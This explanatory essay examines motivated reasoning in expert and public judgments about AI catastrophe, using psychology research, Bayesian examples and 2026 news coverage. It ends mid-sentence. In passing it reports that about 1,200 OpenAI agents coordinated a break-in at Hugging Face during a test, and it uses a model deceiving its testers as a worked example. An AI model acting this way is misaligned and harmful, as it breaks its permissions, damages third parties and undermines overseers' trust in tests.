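# Motivated reasoning in expert and public judgments about AI catastrophe

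## What motivated reasoning is, and why AI catastrophe invites it

Motivated reasoning occurs when the conclusion a person wants to reach influences how they weigh the evidence. Social psychologists have argued about it since at least the 1950s, mostly in relation to people's beliefs about themselves, their health and their politics. In debates about AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control caused by AI, each side accuses the other of it. Skeptical people, who judge the risk low, suspect concerned people of wanting drama, importance or investment. Concerned people, who judge the risk high, suspect skeptical people of avoiding a possibility that is unbearable or bad for business. Both suspicions could be correct about some people without changing the size of the risk.

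Before the phrase "artificial intelligence" existed, Turing (1950) described people's reluctance to face the idea that machines could think. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he called one objection he expected "Heads in the Sand": "The consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so let us trust that they never will. He wrote that people seldom put it that openly, but that it affects most of those who consider the matter, because they like to think humans are superior to the rest of creation and in no danger of losing their "commanding position". He expected the feeling to be strong among intellectuals, who value the power of thinking more highly than others do. He suggested consolation rather than offering a refutation. People who reason this way judge whether something is true by how bad it would be, without relying on any fact about machines. Turing's diagnosis does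 not show that machines can think, and he argued for that in the rest of the paper by answering other objections on their merits.

The dispute reached a wide public in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic because he thought the companies were not acting responsibly (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), backed him in a post that put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top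 AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). By contrast, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said he had "zero concerns" about extinction and called Anthropic's chief executive "deluded" (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", though he granted that AI carries many real risks and defended Coxon against personal smears. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

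### Accuracy goals and directional goals

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) defines a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a reasoning task. She distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants to reach the true conclusion, whatever it turns out to be, from directional goals, where a person wants to reach a particular conclusion. Much of the later research on motivated reasoning starts from this distinction.

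People put more effort into reasoning when their goal is to be accurate. Subjects who expect to justify their judgments to others rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, and they consider more alternatives. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, this expectation helped only if subjects learned they would have to justify themselves before they saw the evidence. More effort also doesn't help when people believe a faulty method is the right one, because they then apply that method more thoroughly.

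Kunda's account centers on a limit to directional goals. People try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can muster the evidence for it. They don't notice that they have consulted only part of what they know, and that with a different wish they might have built the opposite case just as sincerely. Kunda borrows the term "illusion of objectivity" for this. In one set of experiments, researchers led some subjects to believe that extraversion helps people succeed and others to believe that introversion does. Both extraverts and introverts shifted their view of themselves toward whichever trait they had heard praised. But what they already knew about themselves limited the shift, and the extraverts still described themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts did.

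A person with a motive to believe that AI is safe, or that it is deadly, will therefore have arguments for that belief, quite possibly good ones, and will sincerely think those arguments are the only reason they hold it.

### Where in the reasoning a motive acts

People begin their search for evidence in memory, and what they want to believe affects what they recall. When experimenters had praised introversion, subjects recalled more examples of their own introverted behavior, and recalled them sooner. People who had just heard that caffeine is bad for health reported drinking less of it recently than people who had heard that it is good. Someone who hopes the risk from AI is small can recall many technological panics that came to nothing, while someone who hopes it is large can recall many accidents that experts had declared impossible. Both sets of examples may be accurate.

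A motive can change how hard a person examines evidence. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Both groups raised reasonable complaints about small samples, non-random selection and missing controls, but each was harsher about the study whose result it disagreed with. Afterwards the two groups disagreed more than before. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's description of this double standard. People ask whether the evidence compels them to accept a conclusion they dislike, but only whether it allows them to accept one they like. An experiment in which an AI model deceives its testers could easily pass the lenient test and fail the strict one. Yudkowsky, who has since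 become one of the best-known voices on the concerned side, also cites work by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge in which politically knowledgeable students showed more of this bias, since they knew more that they could use against unwelcome arguments. If that holds outside politics, expertise in AI does not protect people from the bias.

Motives also affect when people stop reasoning. Arie Kruglanski, another psychologist, describes reasoning as a sequence that "freezes" at some point, and a directional goal can make it freeze as soon as a welcome answer appears. The evidence for this effect is thinner. In an experiment that Kunda ran with Rasyid Sanitioso, subjects said how many athletic contests they would want to watch before predicting the final rankings. Those who expected the watching to be laborious came to believe that predictability rises steeply with the number of contests, which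 let them conclude that a small number would be enough. Kunda concedes that these subjects may just have thought harder and found a useful rule. Still, the pattern is familiar from reading about disputed subjects, where people find the rebuttal they were hoping for and do not look for the reply to it.

### Errors, lies and values

People often reason badly without wanting a particular conclusion to be true. In a task that Peter Wason devised in 1960, subjects had to discover a rule that the triplet 2-4-6 fits. Most guessed something like "numbers increasing by two", tried 8-10-12, heard that it fitted and confidently announced their rule. The actual rule was any three numbers in ascending order, and only 21 percent found it, though subjects had no stake in what the rule was. Yudkowsky calls such errors "cold", as opposed to "hot" errors, which involve emotionally charged beliefs. A forecaster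 who collects only cases that support their view of AI may be making only a cold error.

For a time, critics argued that all supposed motivated reasoning was "cold", meaning that people's prior beliefs could explain it without any role for their desires. Supporters of capital punishment have other beliefs that give them reason to doubt a contrary study, and smokers who dismiss a health report may have already thought smoking fairly safe. Kunda responded with a study designed to hold prior beliefs constant. Women and men read an article claiming that caffeine endangers women's health. Women who drank a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who drank little. Consumption made no difference among men, who had presumably heard the same things about caffeine, or among women when the article described the danger as mild. The extra doubt appeared only in people with something serious to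 lose. The design is clever, but it assumes that men and women who drank a lot of caffeine started with the same beliefs, and nobody in the AI dispute has such a clear comparison group.

Motivated reasoning also differs from lying and salesmanship, because a motivated reasoner believes the conclusion and a liar or salesman need not. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, stresses that needs and goals unconsciously steer careful analysis as well as gut reactions, even in expert scientists. Critics of the AI companies often mean salesmanship. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports the charge that Anthropic and OpenAI talk up their products to raise their valuations and attract rules that would favor established firms. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, starts from a similar suspicion, that the industry has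 imposed the extinction story on everyone else, but adds that technology leaders have cultivated the myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it. These accusations need separate evidence. Private messages that contradicted the public warnings would support the charge of salesmanship and count against the claim that the leaders believe their own story.

People can also agree on every fact and differ in what they value. Suppose two people both put the chance of AI catastrophe at 1 percent, and neither has misjudged any evidence. One wants to halt development, while the other has a sick child and wants the medical research to go faster.

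### Probability, severity and the decision to act

Much of the confusion comes from running together how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and what anyone should do about it. Take an invented case. Let the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people be 1 in 1,000. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the number of deaths, is

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 lives.

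If an $80 billion safety program cut the chance of catastrophe from 0.1 percent to 0.09 percent, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation, at $100,000 each, which many people would consider cheap. So a small probability can justify a large effort, even though the odds in this example are 999 to 1 against a catastrophe without the program. Also counting the loss of all future generations makes the case for the program much stronger but doesn't change the probability of catastrophe.

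An opponent of the program could reasonably reply that it might not reduce the risk at all, that it might delay cures that would have saved more people, or that 1 in 1,000 might be far too high. Only the last reply is about the probability, but it is tempting to rest the whole argument on that number. People who want action are tempted to raise it, since 0.1 percent sounds like nothing, and people who dislike the action are tempted to lower it. In Turing's "Heads in the Sand" objection, people judge the outcome less likely because it would be so bad.

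Surveys show how much these judgments differ. The Quinnipiac question was about concern, and a person who thinks extinction very unlikely can sensibly be very concerned about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6 percent named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. They may not have thought the matter through, or they may believe politicians can do nothing about it, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

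### Why AI catastrophe leaves motives so much room

If the need for a plausible case limits motivated reasoning, that limit is weakest where the evidence supports several plausible cases. David Dunning and colleagues found that people rate themselves above average mainly on ambiguous traits, such as sensitivity, which they can define in ways that suit them. The effect shrank when the experimenters supplied a specific definition. "Loss of control" and "superintelligence" are at least as open to interpretation as "sensitivity". According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, Hubinger considers the risk from current models low but worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems help build more powerful successors. A critic who replies that today's chatbots are harmless is not disputing that concern.

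There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the probability of one. Yudkowsky observes that humanity has never experienced an extinction event and suspects that people underestimate the risk for that reason, much as residents of flood plains treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. The lack of past cases can also lead people to overestimate the risk, because they rely on imagination instead. He warns against treating films such as *The Terminator* as precedents and against finding a scenario more convincing because it is detailed. In one study, a group of professional forecasters assigned a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations than another group assigned to a break for any reason, even though the first cannot be more probable than the second. A detailed account of an AI takeover can inflate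 its perceived probability in the same way, and so can a detailed account of why all will be well.

There is also no agreed reference class, or set of similar cases from which to take a starting rate. AI can be grouped with other new technologies, all of which humanity has so far survived, or with encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one, which have a much grimmer record. Both choices are defensible, so people's wishes can influence which one they make. In an experiment by Zvi Ginossar and Yaacov Trope, subjects estimated the chance that a green cab had caused an accident, given a witness's report and the share of green cabs in the city. People usually ignore that share, but subjects who had to answer as the green cab company's lawyer used it, and gave lower estimates when green cabs were rare. The lawyer's incentive was enough to make them use the statistic, though,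 as Kunda allows, it may only have made them think harder.

People who forecast AI catastrophe get feedback slowly or not at all. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the true answer to some factual question, and about 43 percent of the answers fell outside the ranges. A new group reduced its misses from 34 percent to 19 percent after practice, with scores and a long explanation. Forecasters of extinction get no such practice. If Hubinger's figure is right, ten years without a catastrophe are up to 90 percent likely; if the true figure is 1 in 1,000, they are 99.9 percent likely. Ten such years would therefore not show that either side was wrong, and after extinction nobody would be left to check the forecasts. Nearer events do supply some evidence. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) recounts how some 1,200 OpenAI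 agents coordinated a break-in at the technology company Hugging Face during a test that summer. But the two sides disagree about how much evidence such an incident provides about extinction. Yudkowsky cites one of his own forecasts as an example of confidence without feedback. He once gave a 90 percent chance that AI would be developed between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018, and later called the statement "complete gibberish".

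People don't necessarily think more carefully when their survival is at stake, because high stakes strengthen their other wishes as well as the wish to be right. Kunda suspected that the combination often makes bias worse, because a person who works harder builds a better case for the preferred answer, but she noted that no one had yet tested this. Yudkowsky points to experiments in which large payments for accuracy, in one case worth three months' salary, failed to remove errors. He also observes, without data, that talk of human extinction puts people in a different frame of mind, in which they calmly discuss a prospect that includes the deaths of their own families. When he wrote, there was no experimental research on the psychology of existential risk, so he extrapolated almost entirely from studies of topics such as flood insurance, dice sequences and general-knowledge questions.

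The same essay warns that someone who learns a list of biases has learned new ways to dismiss opponents, since any true idea that makes a person uncomfortable will look like the product of some bias. Yudkowsky's rule is to deal with an opponent's factual mistakes first: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" The writing of September 2026 mixes factual claims with judgments about opponents' psychology. Futrelle's headline calls skeptics "deniers", and his article then describes what the agents did. Newport, in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, calls the insiders' rhetoric "deranged" and then tries to explain which kind of AI system Hubinger must have had in mind. Only the description of the agents and the explanation of the system can help a reader estimate the risk.

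## How to tell motivated reasoning from honest disagreement

To show that a wish has distorted someone's judgment, a critic needs some idea of what the judgment would have been without the wish. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) counts this among the field's open problems, because psychologists can measure a bias without knowing whether motivated reasoning or some other process produced it. Most attempts to solve the problem start from Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

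### How far evidence should move a belief

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 20 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 4, meaning one chance that the claim is true for every four that it is false. When new evidence arrives,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In a hypothetical case, the claim is that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and the evidence is a laboratory test in which a model deceived its testers. Two people agree that such a result has a 60 percent chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3.

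The skeptical person starts at 1 percent, which is odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 3 gives 3 to 99, or about 3 percent. The concerned person starts at 30 percent, which is odds of 3 to 7, which the same multiplication raises to 9 to 7, or about 56 percent.

Both people gave the report the same weight and did the arithmetic correctly, yet the gap between their probabilities has grown from 29 percentage points to 53. The concerned person's odds are still about 42 times the skeptical person's, as they were before the test. An observer who knew only the four percentages might wrongly think that one person had dismissed the evidence and the other had embraced it too eagerly. More evidence of the same kind would eventually bring the two together. After eight independent results of this strength, their probabilities would be 98.5 percent and 99.96 percent. But people rarely agree so closely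 on how strong a piece of evidence about AI is, and without that agreement honest people can stay far apart for a long time.

In motivated reasoning, the likelihood ratio itself depends on what the person hopes. Kahan, in *“Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm” (PMRP)*, defines the political kind this way: people adjust the weight they give to evidence according to whether it supports the position of their own side. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, writes the idea as a formula for how people judge a news source, and it carries over to other claims. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the motive becomes one more term:

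log(new odds) = log(old odds) + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × motive.

The motive term measures how much more attractive the person would find it for the claim to be true than false. φ is the person's susceptibility to that motive, which is zero for someone who follows Bayes' rule. A motivated reasoner updates as if their own preference were an extra piece of evidence. If the skeptical person's hope multiplies the odds by one third, it cancels the test result and they stay at 1 percent. If the concerned person's wish for vindication multiplies the odds by 3, the combined factor is 9 instead of 3, and they move to 79 percent.

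Kahan distinguishes motivated reasoning from confirmation bias, in which people weigh evidence by whether it fits what they already believe. The two are hard to tell apart because people's allegiances have usually shaped their existing beliefs. They should be easier to tell apart on new subjects, because people who have no settled beliefs about a technology have nothing to confirm. If these people split along political lines as soon as they read about it, confirmation bias is a poor explanation.

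A person can fairly assign evidence a likelihood ratio near 1, which leaves their belief unchanged. Someone may think that AI companies would publish alarming test results about equally often whether or not their models were dangerous, because alarm attracts attention and money. Such results should not change that person's mind. A person concerned about AI can likewise dismiss a company's reassuring safety report if they think the company would be about as likely to publish it either way. Kahan mentions another innocent reason for not updating, which is that people who have heard many arguments on a subject may have taken the evidence into account before the experimenter showed it to them. The distrust of a source might itself be motivated, but one cannot tell that from the refusal to update. One would have to know how the person came to distrust the source, and whether they are as hard on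 sources with similar interests whose conclusions they welcome.

The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that much of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change fits another account equally well, in which people want the truth but differ in whom they find credible. Williams (2023) cites them in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* and describes how this could work. If conservatives hear about climate change from liberal scientists they distrust, and hear rebuttals from commentators they trust, they can come to doubt it without wanting to. Most people cannot check the science themselves and have to trust someone. Both accounts predict the same survey answers and much the same reactions to a new study, which researchers call observational equivalence. People who trust the wrong sources in good faith still end up with false beliefs.

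### Why the usual experiments cannot isolate a motive

Surveys cannot settle whether people are engaged in motivated reasoning, and Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the two most common experimental designs do not settle it either. In what they call Outcome Switching, researchers describe the same research methods to everyone but vary whether the conclusion suits the subject's political side. In what they call Party Cues, researchers present the same information to everyone but vary which party endorses it. People tend to judge the version aligned with their own side more favorably, and researchers have often taken this as proof of motivated reasoning. The argument against that inference has four premises.

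1. An experiment shows that a motive changed people's reasoning only if the random assignment changed the motive and nothing else that affects reasoning. Statisticians call this condition excludability.
2. Experimenters cannot assign people a political identity. They recruit people who already have one and vary whether the information suits it.
3. People with different politics have also read different things and hold different beliefs about the specific issue. Information that offends a person's politics therefore usually contradicts what the person already believes.
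4. A contradiction with prior beliefs changes how people judge information even when they have no political stake in it.

So an experimenter who switches a study's conclusion changes two things at once, and either could explain the difference in people's reactions. The evidence for the last premise includes experiments on plain logic. Williams notes that people are more likely to call an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, even when the conclusion is that roses are living things.

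That tendency is an error, but prior beliefs can also affect how people rate a study without any error. Suppose the two people in the earlier example both think there is a 50 percent chance that the laboratory is competent. A competent laboratory always finds the truth, and an incompetent one reports danger half the time, whether or not the danger is real. A report of danger then has a probability of 75 percent if the danger is real and 25 percent if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is again 3 and the two people again move to about 3 and 56 percent. But the report should also change their estimates of the chance that the laboratory is competent, to 37.5 percent for the concerned person and 2 percent for the skeptical person. If an experimenter asked them how good the research was, they would disagree sharply, though neither would be biased.

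People's stated opinion of a study can also differ from what they learn from it. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, point out that the women who doubted the research in Kunda's caffeine experiment still came to think it substantially more likely that they would get the disease it warned of. An experimenter who asked only for their opinion of the research would have missed this change.

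If Tappin, Pennycook and Rand are right, many experiments are compatible with either a lot of motivated reasoning or very little.

### The case that motive is still at work

A person who keeps their opinion after reading contrary evidence may have given it full weight but started from a strong prior belief. Kahan agrees that many experiments on motivated reasoning fail to rule this out, but he thinks the best ones do. Researchers who show liberals evidence for nuclear power and conservatives evidence for climate change cannot compare the results, because one body of evidence may be stronger. Kahan prefers to show both groups the same evidence, such as a film of a protest, and vary its political meaning, so that its strength cannot differ between groups. Viewers may still start with different beliefs, however, such as that protesters on their own side behave better. Kahan's appeal to new subjects,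 such as nanotechnology, is a better reply, though people who have never heard of a technology can still have general views about industry and regulators.

Having many experiments helps less than it seems to. Williams reports that Peter Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 of them, with over 18,000 participants, and found that both Democrats and Republicans favored information that suited their side. In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), they defend including only studies that asked both liberals and conservatives to make the judgments. This is a good safeguard against finding bias in only one party because nobody looked for it in the other. But it doesn't show whether participants favored information because they wanted it to be true or because it fit what they already believed. Pooling experiments that share this flaw only gives a more precise estimate of an effect that either could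 explain.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich instead argues that motivated reasoning produced the prior beliefs. Williams, who is on the same side of the debate, replies that this may be true but that the experiments don't show where people's beliefs came from.

Williams himself judges theories by how well they explain the whole pattern of findings. He proposes that people who identify with a party become motivated to advocate for it, and so think like its press secretary. A good press secretary respects the facts, because people see through an obvious falsehood, but always finds an interpretation that helps the client. During the Iraq war, Democrats and Republicans in one sample came to agree on the number of American casualties and on the failure to find weapons of mass destruction, but they disagreed about whether the number was high and why nobody had found the weapons. Partisans also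 come to believe distressing things, such as exaggerated accounts of a threat their party promises to fight, which would be odd if they believed only what was pleasant. Williams argues that differences in information can explain why the parties disagree, but not why each party's errors so regularly favor it.

One could reply that partisan media produce flattering errors and their audiences trust them in good faith. Williams answers that the slant of these media is plain to see, and that people who want the truth are usually careful about whom they believe. This is plausible, but honest people may notice less than he supposes. The theory is also easiest to apply to political parties, because everyone knows which facts about the economy help the party in power. It is much less clear which belief about AI serves an AI company, since the belief that its product could end the world might frighten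 regulators or attract investors.

### Designs that separate wishes from beliefs

Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, writes that most scholars now agree that a successful test requires experimenters to change people's desires directly, and he argues that nobody had yet done this cleanly. Little and Nunnari (2025) come close in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, which uses the fact that multiplication gives the same result in any order. Someone who follows Bayes' rule multiplies their odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence, so they should end up with the same odds whichever piece they saw first. A motivated reasoner may not, because someone who already knows which conclusion they want can pay less attention to evidence against it.

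In their first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents among politicians in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show either Democratic or Republican supporters. An endorsement from a person's own party influenced how they intended to vote more than twice as much as an argument in favor of the measure. But the endorsement had no more influence when people saw it before the argument than when they saw it after, so the researchers found no sign that party loyalty had changed how people processed the argument. In the second study, the researchers removed the party labels and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. People assigned to argue in favor were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against when they learned their side only after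 reading the information, and nearly 12 percent more likely when they knew their side from the start.

The second result is good evidence of motive, since chance alone decided which side each person wanted to defend. But order can also matter because of how memory works, apart from any motive, and when the researchers tested whether people remembered more of the information that helped their side, the difference was small and not statistically significant. The design also can't detect motivated reasoning that happened before the experiment. A person whose hopes shaped their starting belief, but who then weighs new evidence fairly, behaves like an honest person with the same starting belief. Little and Nunnari think almost no design could tell the two apart. They suggest, more speculatively, that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because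 they spend so much time arguing. If that is also true of AI, people who argue about it in public, whether they warn of catastrophe or ridicule the warnings, have more reason to suspect their own reasoning than people who only listen.

Thaler tests for motivated reasoning by giving people messages from which they should learn nothing. Subjects first answer a factual question, for instance about crime under Barack Obama, with a number that they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. They then receive a message that the truth is higher or lower than their number. The message comes from a source that either always tells the truth or always lies, and they have to guess which. Since both directions seemed equally likely to them, neither message gives them any reason to trust the source more. Yet about 1,000 Americans judged messages that favored their party 9 percentage points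 more likely to be true than messages that went against it. Their trust in messages on neutral topics fell in between. The effect appeared on eight of nine political topics, and again in a new sample a year later.

Prior beliefs cannot easily explain this, because the method builds each message around the subject's own belief. But the effect is modest. If the two judgments were 54.5 and 45.5 percent, the odds held by two people with opposite motives who received the same message would differ by a factor of about 1.4. The odds held by the skeptical and concerned people in the example above differ by a factor of 42. About ten such messages could produce a gap that large if the bias had its full effect each time, but Thaler's experiment did not test whether it does. Little and Nunnari object that real political information hardly ever takes this form.

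Researchers can also give people evidence of known strength and compare their new beliefs with what Bayes' rule requires. In *Bayesian or biased?*, 501 Americans judged the probability that each of 16 political statements was true, with eight favorable to each party. After each judgment, they saw a signal of "true" or "false" that they knew was correct two times out of three. A "true" signal had a likelihood ratio of 2, so someone who started at 60 percent, or odds of 3 to 2, should have moved to 6 to 2, or 75 percent. Someone who reported 80 percent had gone five points too far.

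People who did well on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the correct figure than people who did badly. The low scorers tended to move too far on unwelcome signals and not far enough on welcome ones. The high scorers moved less on unwelcome signals and more on welcome ones, which would look like political bias without the benchmark but brought them closer to it on both. A second study also gave little support to the idea that analytic thinking magnifies bias. This counts against the worry, from the work by Taber and Lodge that Yudkowsky cites, that clever and well-informed people are the most biased. It does not remove that worry, because the students in Taber and Lodge's work judged verbal arguments, which leave more room for ingenuity than the word "true". The method also takes people's starting beliefs as given and needs evidence whose strength everyone accepts, but much of the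 dispute over AI is about how strong the evidence is.

Researchers can also test whether people mean what they say by paying them for correct answers. If a gap between two groups shrinks when money depends on accuracy, some people had been giving answers that favored their side without believing them. Dolan (2020), in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, reports on research that concluded that factual disagreements between Democrats and Republicans mostly reflect real differences in belief. But people who have convinced themselves of something will bet on it, so a gap that survives payment could come from wishes or from different information. Nobody could collect on a correct prediction of extinction, so in the case of AI catastrophe, payment can test sincerity only on nearer questions, such as whether a model will pass a certain test by next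 year.

### What an accusation of motive can establish

Even if one of these methods showed that a particular person's reasoning about AI was motivated, their conclusion might still be true. Rejecting a claim because of how someone came to believe it is the genetic fallacy. A researcher whose salary depends on AI being dangerous may have found a sound argument that it is, and the argument would be no better if someone with no salary at stake had found it.

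A speaker's motive does matter when the listener is relying on the speaker's word. Suppose a listener puts the risk at 10 percent, hears an expert's warning, gives it a likelihood ratio of 3 and moves to 25 percent. If the listener then learns that the expert would have issued the warning regardless of the facts, they should go back to 10 percent. They should not drop to 1 percent, because a worthless warning is not evidence of safety. Likewise, learning that an executive would have called AI safe regardless of the facts is not evidence of danger.

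In 2023, readers of an online forum discussed a forecasting tournament that Tetlock had helped to run. Superforecasters, people with measured records of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, had given much lower estimates of the probability of extinction from AI than specialists had. One reader attributed the specialists' higher estimates to the large rewards in money and status that AI safety workers could expect for exaggerating the danger. Another replied that one could just as well say that AI developers profit from playing the danger down. The explanation would apply equally to nuclear war or climate change, whose experts' careers also depend on the problem. The second reader accepted that motivated reasoning might account for part of the gap but wanted evidence for it. A third pointed out that the tournament had recruited AI specialists, many of whom did not seem to work on safety,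 but later became less sure of that.

The second reader's reply suggests a test for an accusation of motive, which is whether the reverse accusation sounds equally convincing. If it does, the accusation explains neither camp's beliefs. A critic can find a plausible motive for almost any opinion about AI, whether or not the motive influenced it. A plausible motive is therefore about as likely to exist if the opinion is biased as if it is not. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so by Bayes' rule, finding one should barely change our estimate of whether the opinion is biased. Both camps may still be biased, but finding out requires other evidence.

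People worried about AI risk make the same kind of accusation. In another online discussion, a writer who thought the risk severe listed motives on both sides. According to the writer, people who warn of catastrophe are loyal to their group and want events to prove them right, but many of them also love technology and would be delighted to learn that AI is safe and will soon cure diseases. The writer judged that these motives favor one conclusion overall. The list is fair-minded, but that judgment is a guess, because nobody had measured the strength of any of the motives.

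An accusation of motivated reasoning can be tested if it predicts something that would be different if the motive were reversed. If salaries shape estimates of the risk, people who move from a safety organization to a company that sells AI should lower their estimates, and people who move the other way should raise them. Comparing safety researchers with everyone else would not show whether salaries have this effect, because people who already think the risk is high are more likely to become safety researchers. Following the same people from one job to the next would be better evidence, though people also change jobs because they have changed their minds.

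## Dread: how fear raises or suppresses a judged risk

Fear could bias people on either side of the AI debate, pushing some toward high estimates of the risk and making others unwilling to examine it. Psychologists have seen both reactions to other dangers and have a theory about when each occurs.

### What people rate when they rate a risk

In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published a study in which 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon judged 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. One group judged how risky each item was. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item 20 times as risky got 200. Another group judged the benefits in the same way. Everyone then rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales:

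- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- how soon the harm follows
- how well the people exposed to it understand it
- how well scientists understand it
- how far skill or care can prevent it
- how new it is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it at gut level
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Ratings on these scales overlap a good deal. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans in *What makes risk acceptable* (2016), and the hazards people dreaded more tended to be those whose mishaps they expected to be fatal, with a correlation of 0.75 (1 would be a perfect match). Fischhoff and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions that could account for such overlaps, and found two. "Dread risk" combined gut-level dread with the expectation of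 certain death and many victims. "Unknown risk" covered dangers that are new, delayed, poorly understood and not freely chosen. By the time of Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), dread risk also included a lack of control. The names are the researchers' interpretation, since factor analysis shows only which ratings rise and fall together.

Nuclear power became the standard example. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein compared three lay groups with professional risk assessors. League members and students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, business club members ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it 20th. The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to mean only annual deaths by "risk", while lay ratings followed them only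 loosely.

Lay people differed from experts mainly in how deadly a disaster they expected. Almost 40 percent expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were a disastrous one, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. A government study of reactor safety had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it happening in the next year. The researchers could predict the risk ratings of League members and students almost perfectly from dread, lethality and the deaths these people expected in normal and disastrous years. None of the nine characteristics was related to the experts' ratings.

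In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber's lay participants ranked the risks in nearly the same order as the League members had (a rank correlation of 0.83). Nuclear power came second to handguns in risk and first in dread.

But these studies compare hazards, using ratings averaged over many people. They show that dreaded hazards also seem risky, but dread could raise the judged risk, or people could dread what they already consider dangerous. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky came closer to showing a cause in 1983. People who read a distressing newspaper-style account of a death gave higher estimates of how many people die from various causes than people who had not read it, even for causes unrelated to the story. The story was no evidence about those causes, so the mood it created is the most likely explanation. A frightening film about AI could raise a viewer's estimate of AI risk in the same way,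 and so could bad news about something else.

### How judged benefits affect judged risks

People often judge a technology by whether they feel good or bad about it, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. Someone who likes a technology tends to judge its benefits high and its risks low, and someone who dislikes it does the reverse. In an experiment published in 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues told people only about a technology's risks or only about its benefits, for instance that the benefits were large, and found that this changed how people judged the other. Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment in two larger studies and again found a strong negative relationship between judged risk and judged benefit across three technologies.

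Inference, as well as feeling, might lead people to judge a useful technology as less risky, since they could reasonably assume that engineers have put a lot of work into making it safe. People can also judge risk and benefit separately when they try. Fox-Glassman and Weber told participants to ignore risks when judging benefits and to ignore benefits when judging risks, and found no correlation between the two sets of scores. Nuclear power scored high on both.

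With advanced AI, there is a specific reason to judge benefits and risks separately. The ability to plan and do research without help would make a system more useful for curing diseases and also harder to stop if it pursued the wrong goal. Someone who expects very capable AI therefore has reason to rate both high, and someone who thinks the technology is overhyped has reason to rate both low. A person's estimate of extinction risk would be more suspect if it rose after they read about AI companies using artists' work without permission, or fell after a chatbot helped them with their taxes, because neither experience is much evidence of whether people could control a far more capable system.

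### Probability neglect

Fear can also make people pay less attention to how likely an outcome is. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Others imagined some chance of losing $20. The median answers were:

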